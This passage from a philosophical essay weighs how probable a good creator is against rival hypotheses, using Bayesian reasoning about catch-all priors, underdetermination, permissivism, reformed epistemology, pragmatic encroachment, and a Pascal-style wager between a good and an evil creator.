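Renz and Bell discuss the objection that these advantages are trivial. If you find a fresh pie on your windowsill, "someone left a pie" is bound to be more probable than "Angel, my old school friend, left a pie", because it leaves open who left it. Philosophical theism has this trivial advantage over Christianity if it is only the claim that there is a caring creator, since Christianity entails that claim. If it also includes the claim that the Christian doctrines are false, it is a real competitor, like the claim that someone other than Angel left the pie, and is no longer guaranteed to be more probable than Christianity.

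Philosophical theism is a rival to Christianity, but if its creator is perfectly good, it is itself a version of theism. The same is true of Lataster's deistic god if it has unlimited power, knowledge and goodness and merely keeps quiet. A creator who doesn't intervene because it doesn't care is instead an indifferent creator. Someone who starts to take the first two views seriously may therefore move probability from Christianity to another version of theism, leaving theism as a whole about as probable as before.

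### Why counting doesn't settle it

If we give every option an equal probability, the probability of theism depends on how we divide the options. It is 1/2 if the options are theism and its denial, and 1/3 if they are a good creator, some other creator and no creator. Yujin Nagasawa, whom Kopf discusses, sorts views of ultimate reality into seven kinds according to how God and the world are related. On this list, traditional theism would get 1/7 and would have to share it with deism. But if we listed Judaism, Christianity, Islam, philosophical theism and naturalism instead, theism would get 4/5, because four of the five options are versions of it.

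The hypotheses on an infinite list can't all have the same positive probability. If each had a probability of one in a million, the first two million would have a total probability of 2. If each had a probability of zero, the total would be zero, even though one of them is supposed to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Infinity* describes Bruno de Finetti's solution, which gives up the rule that the probability of an infinite list is the sum of its members' probabilities. Each hypothesis can then have a probability of zero while the whole list has a probability of one. But Howson (2024), in *Beyond finite additivity*, reports a proof by Lester Dubins that giving up this rule has a strongly paradoxical consequence.

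Saward (2017), in *The problem of invoking infinite polytheisms*, raises this difficulty against a similar argument, in which Lataster and Herman Philipse count the ways there could be many gods. Saward also objects that other ways of dividing the possibilities are just as reasonable, and that the argument proves too much. Lataster (2019), in *The Problem of Polytheisms Remains*, replies that Saward hasn't shown polytheism to be improbable. That may be true, but Saward can show that counting these possibilities doesn't make polytheism probable without showing that it is improbable.

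The argument proves too much. As Miller pointed out, the law that all copper conducts electricity also has endless rivals, so giving each hypothesis an equal share of the probability would make that law as improbable as it makes theism.

Lataster suggests that anyone who dislikes infinity can use a googol of gods (a one followed by a hundred zeros). Each god can then have an equal share of the probability, but a theist can lengthen the list too, by counting separately a good creator who made one universe, one who made two, and so on up to a googol. With a googol of good creators and a googol of others, equal shares would return theism to a probability of 1/2.

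Infinitely many hypotheses can each have a positive probability if their shares are unequal. If the first has a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on, the total is 1. Theism has a probability of 1/2 if it comes first and about 0.001 if it comes tenth, though it has infinitely many rivals either way. Its probability therefore depends on how much probability each rival should have.

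### Weighing an incomplete list

We can group rival hypotheses that predict the same things and weigh each group as a whole. A god who knows a trillion facts and a god who knows one more would presumably make much the same world. If a group of such gods has a total prior of 0.05, and the evidence has a probability of 0.2 under each, the group's prior times its likelihood is 0.01, however many members it has.

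We can group unstated rivals in the same way. Of the 0.3 reserved for them in the earlier example, someone might give 0.2 to rivals on which the evidence has a probability of 0.01, 0.07 to those on which it has a probability of 0.2, and 0.03 to those on which it has a probability of 0.9. The products add up to 0.043, and theism's posterior is 0.46. These weights are guesses, but writing them down shows that the 0.03 given to rivals that fit the evidence very well contributes more to the total than the other 0.27.

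Contrived rivals, such as the god who is waiting for the cockroaches, deserve very little weight because nobody has any reason to propose them except to lengthen the list of rivals. But many tiny weights can add up, so we have to judge the group's total weight as well as each member's.

When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, it can take its prior from the catch-all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease. A doctor's catch-all covered it as one of the unknown causes before the discovery, and afterwards it is a separate possibility. Suppose someone in the earlier example had given the unstated rivals a likelihood of 0.1, so that theism stood at 0.50. If a new hypothesis then takes 0.05 of the catch-all's 0.3 prior and gives the evidence a probability of 0.8, theism falls to 0.41 but is still four times as probable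 as naturalism.

The ratio of theism's probability to naturalism's doesn't depend on the catch-all, which covers the hypotheses nobody has thought of. Salmon recommends comparing theories in pairs for this reason. Barnard similarly pointed out that likelihoods can justify odds of 2 to 1 on one hypothesis against another, but not odds on that hypothesis against "the rest of the universe". Saying how probable theism is overall requires a view about the catch-all, even if it is unstated. As Miller observes, anyone who gives a hypothesis a posterior probability has already accepted constraints on the priors.

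Draper points out that a single comparison can still show that theism is improbable, if one rival is much more probable. Theists can't use the same method to show that theism is probable, because a hypothesis can be more probable than every stated rival and still be less probable than the unstated rivals combined. Naturalists have the same difficulty in showing that naturalism is probable. In the earlier example, if the unstated rivals made the evidence certain, theism would have a probability of 0.19, naturalism 0.05, and the unstated rivals 0.70.

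## What may one believe if the evidence does not decide?

If a photograph from a party could equally well show a man or his identical twin, it may justify you in believing that one of them was there, but not that it was the man rather than his twin. Sceptics generalise this into the underdetermination principle. As Briesen (2010) puts it in *Reconsidering Closure, Underdetermination, and Infallibilism*, if your evidence for a claim doesn't favour it over some incompatible hypothesis, that evidence doesn't justify you in believing the claim. At most, it justifies you in believing that one or the other is true.

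The principle doesn't require proof. If the man in the photograph is wearing a jacket that the first twin often wears and the second rarely does, the photograph favours the first twin without proving that he was there. But nothing we observe favours a good creator over a perfect imitator, so by this principle our observations don't justify belief in either. If the rival is an evil creator who doesn't imitate a good one perfectly, the principle counts against theism only if our evidence as a whole is balanced between the two.

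### Theism and the external world

Your experiences don't obviously favour the hypothesis that you are reading this over the hypothesis that you are a brain in a vat with the same experiences. An agnostic who uses the principle against theists therefore seems to have to give up most ordinary beliefs too. Jäger makes a similar comparison, using an argument by the philosopher Roger White. An experience of having hands makes it more probable that you have hands, but also that you have convincing fake ones, because both would explain it. The experience therefore can't by itself justify ruling out the fakes, just as an experience of God can't by itself rule out rivals that would also produce it.

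Briesen points out that the sceptic needs a further premise, that all justification comes from evidence. Some philosophers reject this premise and say we may trust our senses by default. Others accept it and argue that the evidence does favour the real world. Huemer, for example, says that a brain in a vat would probably not have coherent experiences. A third group counts simplicity as a kind of evidence that doesn't depend on observation.

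Each of these replies could separate the two cases. Huemer's reply and the appeal to simplicity are much stronger against the vat than against an evil creator. Nobody can cross a road without trusting their senses by default, but millions of people live without any view about who made the universe. An agnostic about creators can therefore consistently believe that roads exist. But being unable to give up a belief is not a reason to think it true, and some theists say that belief in God is also justified by default.

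### Suspending judgement or dividing credence

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus recommended suspending judgement and reported that tranquillity followed. Feezell, a more recent defender of agnosticism, thinks that the world is religiously ambiguous and that indifference to certain religious claims has important benefits. Suspending judgement also avoids an arbitrary choice between hypotheses that the evidence doesn't decide between. A person may suspend judgement on only some questions, for example by being sure that there is a creator but having no opinion about whether it is good.

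William James objected that we can lose as much by staying undecided as by deciding wrongly. A person who never makes up their mind about God still either prays or does not, and if God exists, they may miss the same things that an atheist misses. Suspending judgement also hides differences in probability that matter for how we act. Someone who gives a good creator a probability of 0.45 and an evil one 0.15 may suspend judgement about both, but has more reason to plan for the good one.

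Dividing credence between the hypotheses preserves those differences. In *1% Skepticism*, for example, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2014) is about 99 per cent confident that the world is roughly as it seems. He gives the remaining 1 per cent to the possibility that he is dreaming, is in a small or short-lived computer simulation, or is radically mistaken in some other way. He has a reason to take each of the main sceptical possibilities seriously. Some experts think, for instance, that dreams can feel exactly like waking life. But he sees no reason to give even one chance in a million to the hypothesis that aliens put his brain in a vat last night.

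These small credences can affect what Schwitzgebel does. Walking across an empty campus after reading about dreams, he thought there was perhaps a 0.3 per cent chance that he was dreaming. He tried to fly, because success would have been wonderful and he had almost nothing to lose. He had once been 99.9 per cent confident that there was no God, but his doubts made him an agnostic, since some of the scenarios he took seriously involved a creator. In one, a sadistic adolescent made a temporary Earth to watch people fight. Schwitzgebel doesn't think a benevolent God deserves more of his credence than other gods.

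The main difficulty is choosing the numbers. Schwitzgebel says his 1 per cent could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and people disagree much more widely about creators. Credences also don't tell us whether to adopt a religion. Jäger suggests that faith may need only what Swinburne calls weak belief. You can say you believe Liverpool will win the cup if you think they are more likely to win than any other team, even if you think they will probably lose. Likewise, someone who gives a good creator a probability of 0.4 and each of three rivals 0.2 could have faith in the good creator while thinking that theism is probably false. Jäger finds this reasonable because faith also includes trust, hope and commitment to a way of life. But someone who thinks an evil creator is equally probable can't have even weak belief in a good one.

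### More than one rational answer

Permissivists hold that the same evidence can make more than one attitude rational. In *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, Jackson and LaFore distinguish permissivism about credences from permissivism about belief. For example, it might be rational to give the existence of a good creator a probability of either 0.6 or 0.7, but not rational to disbelieve in one.

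Jackson, in *Permissivism About Religious Belief*, defends the bolder view that theists, atheists and agnostics who share their evidence can all be rational, and that one person can often choose between these positions without new evidence. Jackson cites the philosopher Peter van Inwagen's account of his conversion, in which he could for a time switch at will between picturing the universe as needing no explanation and picturing it as depending on something else, much as people can see the duck-rabbit drawing as either animal.

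Jackson accepts that we should suspend judgement about whether a fair coin will land heads, because the evidence is exactly tied. But Jackson thinks the evidence about God is different, because it includes philosophical arguments, scientific findings, testimony and personal experience, which are hard to weigh on a single scale. This plausibly describes the choice between theism and atheism, but the choice between a good creator and a perfect imitator is much more like the coin toss, because the evidence is tied there too. A permissivist who believes in the good creator therefore has to defend a prior that favours it, and explain whether a prior that favours the imitator would also be rational.

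Jackson (2026) acknowledges in *The Case for Epistemic Options* that most philosophers deny that one person can have this sort of choice. White's objection, as Tokhadze (2022) describes it in *Extreme Permissivism Revisited*, is that evidence supports a hypothesis objectively, so evidence that makes a belief rational for one person makes it rational for everyone. Permissivists can reply that evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to priors, and that people may reasonably start from different ones. This reply works better for small differences than for large ones, given Huemer's objection to treating all priors as permissible.

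A dispute with many sides is also harder to explain by saying that the evidence permits each of them. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* raises this problem for philosophical disputes, which often have three or more sides. It is easier to accept that the same evidence permits both theism and agnosticism than that it also permits belief in an evil creator and in an indifferent one.

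### Belief without argument

You don't infer that you are sitting in a chair from your other beliefs. Philosophers call a belief "properly basic" if it is justified without being inferred from other beliefs, and reformed epistemologists hold that belief in God can be properly basic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reformed Epistemology* traces Plantinga's version to a suggestion by John Calvin, the sixteenth-century reformer, that God has given people an inner awareness of himself.

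Hendricks sets out the theory of justification behind this view. A belief is justified if it comes from properly functioning faculties that successfully aim at truth, operating in a suitable environment, and the believer knows of no good reason to give it up. Plantinga and Hendricks both think a good creator would probably have given us such faculties for recognising its existence. If theism is true, then, belief in God is probably justified, even for someone who has never heard an argument for God's existence.

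This may reassure a believer, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether theism is true. Someone unsure whether there is a good creator should be equally unsure whether believers have such a faculty. Climenhaga (2019), in *Can We Know God?*, notices a similar problem with the theory that our evidence consists of whatever we know. If Jesus rose from the dead and Christians can know this from the New Testament, they may be able to dismiss evidence against it. But if miracles never happen and a sceptic can know that, the sceptic may be able to dismiss reports of the resurrection just as easily.

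Hendricks thinks a believer in an evil creator cannot also claim to need no argument, because such a creator would prefer our beliefs about it to be unjustified. The believer might answer that an all-knowing evil creator made us in its own image, and so gave us some knowledge. Hendricks replies that this knowledge needn't include anything about the creator. For the belief to be justified, there would have to be some evil that the creator probably wanted and that required us to have justified beliefs about the creator, and Hendricks knows of none.

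An evil creator might make itself known because understanding our position would add to our misery. Some torturers likewise want their victims to know who is hurting them and that nobody will come to help. But few people claim to be aware of such a creator, so if it wanted us to know about it, it has mostly failed. Theists can point to many more people who believe in a good creator, but they also have to explain why a creator that wanted everyone to know it has left so many sincere people unaware of it.

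### Whether practical stakes count

Some philosophers think that what is at stake for you can affect whether your belief is justified, a view called pragmatic encroachment. In *Why not believe in an evil God?* (2016), Scrutton illustrates it with Mary, who remembers transferring money at her bank on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on whether the bank is open this Saturday, she seems justified in believing that it will be. If her elderly mother will go hungry unless a transfer arrives, the same memory no longer seems enough. Defenders of the view explain this by saying that you are justified in believing something only if it is rational for you to act as if it were true.

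Scrutton accepts Law's symmetry thesis for the sake of argument and uses this principle to prefer a good creator. In studies of people coping with events like bereavement and divorce, those who thought demons were involved tended to do worse, while those who saw a benevolent purpose tended to do better. Belief in an evil creator might be even more distressing, since nobody could hope to defeat such a creator. Scrutton concludes that it is more rational to live as if the creator were good, and so more justified to believe that the creator is good.

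White objected in correspondence with Scrutton that this would license wishful thinking. A patient can reasonably believe that she will recover if the belief makes recovery more likely, but believing in a good God doesn't make one exist. Scrutton replies that a patient's belief that she *won't* recover may be just as self-fulfilling, so her well-being must be what makes the hopeful belief the rational one. Scrutton also allows well-being to count only when other considerations are equal.

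But Mary's case doesn't support Scrutton's conclusion. Mary needs better evidence because acting on a false belief would hurt her mother, not because holding the belief would make anyone unhappy. Her case therefore shows that high stakes make justification harder to get, but it doesn't show that a comforting belief becomes justified when the evidence is evenly split.

Lancaster-Thomas tests Scrutton's reasoning with a murder trial. The DNA evidence points equally to Sid and his identical twin, Sam. Sid is suicidal and wouldn't mind execution, Sam badly wants to live, and the victim's family will be satisfied if either twin is convicted. Believing that Sid is guilty would have the best consequences, but this doesn't seem to justify the jury in believing it. A defender of pragmatic encroachment can agree, because the danger of executing an innocent man is a reason to demand better evidence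 against either twin. The case is therefore a much better objection to counting a belief's benefits in its favour than to pragmatic encroachment.

Lancaster-Thomas adds that a good creator who valued justice might punish people for choosing beliefs in this way, though a good creator might also forgive them. The more important reply is that Law thinks belief in either creator is unreasonable, so his argument doesn't depend on which belief would make us happier. Lancaster-Thomas allows that Scrutton's argument might still work against the weak version of the challenge.

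Scrutton also recognises that the practical effects of a belief vary. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari traditionally believed in a creator, Gao N!a, who spread disease and whom they fought with all-night healing dances. Anthropologists report that the Ju/'hoansi laughed at stories of his cannibalism, enjoyed the dances, shared their possessions and didn't go to war. If well-being justifies beliefs, belief in a cruel creator might be justified in one society but not in another.

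### A wager between two creators

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that we should bet on God because we could gain endless happiness and would lose little if we were wrong. As Jackson notes in *A Permissivist Defense of Pascal's Wager*, Pascal was arguably considering only Christianity and atheism as live options. An evil creator changes the calculation if it rewards the opposite conduct.

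Suppose that a good creator would give kind people 100 units of happiness after death and take 100 from cruel people, while an evil creator would do the reverse. Suppose also that if neither exists, our conduct makes no difference to what happens after death. If g is the probability that the good creator exists and e the probability that the evil one does, the expected value of kindness is 100g − 100e, and that of cruelty is 100e − 100g.

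| Good creator (g) | Evil creator (e) | Expected value of kindness | Expected value of cruelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 20 | −20 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −20 | 20 |

In the first row the two creators cancel out, so we can decide how to behave for ordinary reasons. Schwitzgebel uses the same idea to answer the worry that a god might damn him for trying to fly. He has no more reason to expect that god than one who would reward him for trying, so he assumes that such remote possibilities cancel. In the other rows, the better bet is to please the more probable creator. In the third row that means being cruel, but only as a way to get happiness for oneself, so anyone who cares about other people still has a reason to be kind.

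The more probable creator determines the better bet only if the stakes are equal. In the second row, if the evil creator gave and took 400 units instead of 100, kindness would have an expected value of 30 − 40 = −10, and cruelty 10. It is also doubtful that an evil creator would reward anyone. If it took 100 units from everybody, the first row would give kindness 20 − 20 = 0 and cruelty −20 − 20 = −40. Kindness would then be the better bet even if the evil creator were more probable, because the evil creator would treat us the same whatever we did.

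Jackson's *Pragmatic Arguments for Theism* distinguishes finite wagers like this one from infinite wagers like Pascal's. If each creator offered infinite happiness and neither punished anyone, kindness and cruelty would both have infinite expected value, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. This would hold even if the good creator were a million times as probable as the evil one. If the creators also imposed infinite punishments, each expected value would be infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

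We could also adopt the rule of choosing whatever gives the best chance of infinite happiness. If the infinite rewards were equally good and there were no infinite punishments, this rule would again favour the more probable creator. But it would require us to accept any finite amount of suffering, for ourselves or others, to raise that chance by one in a billion.
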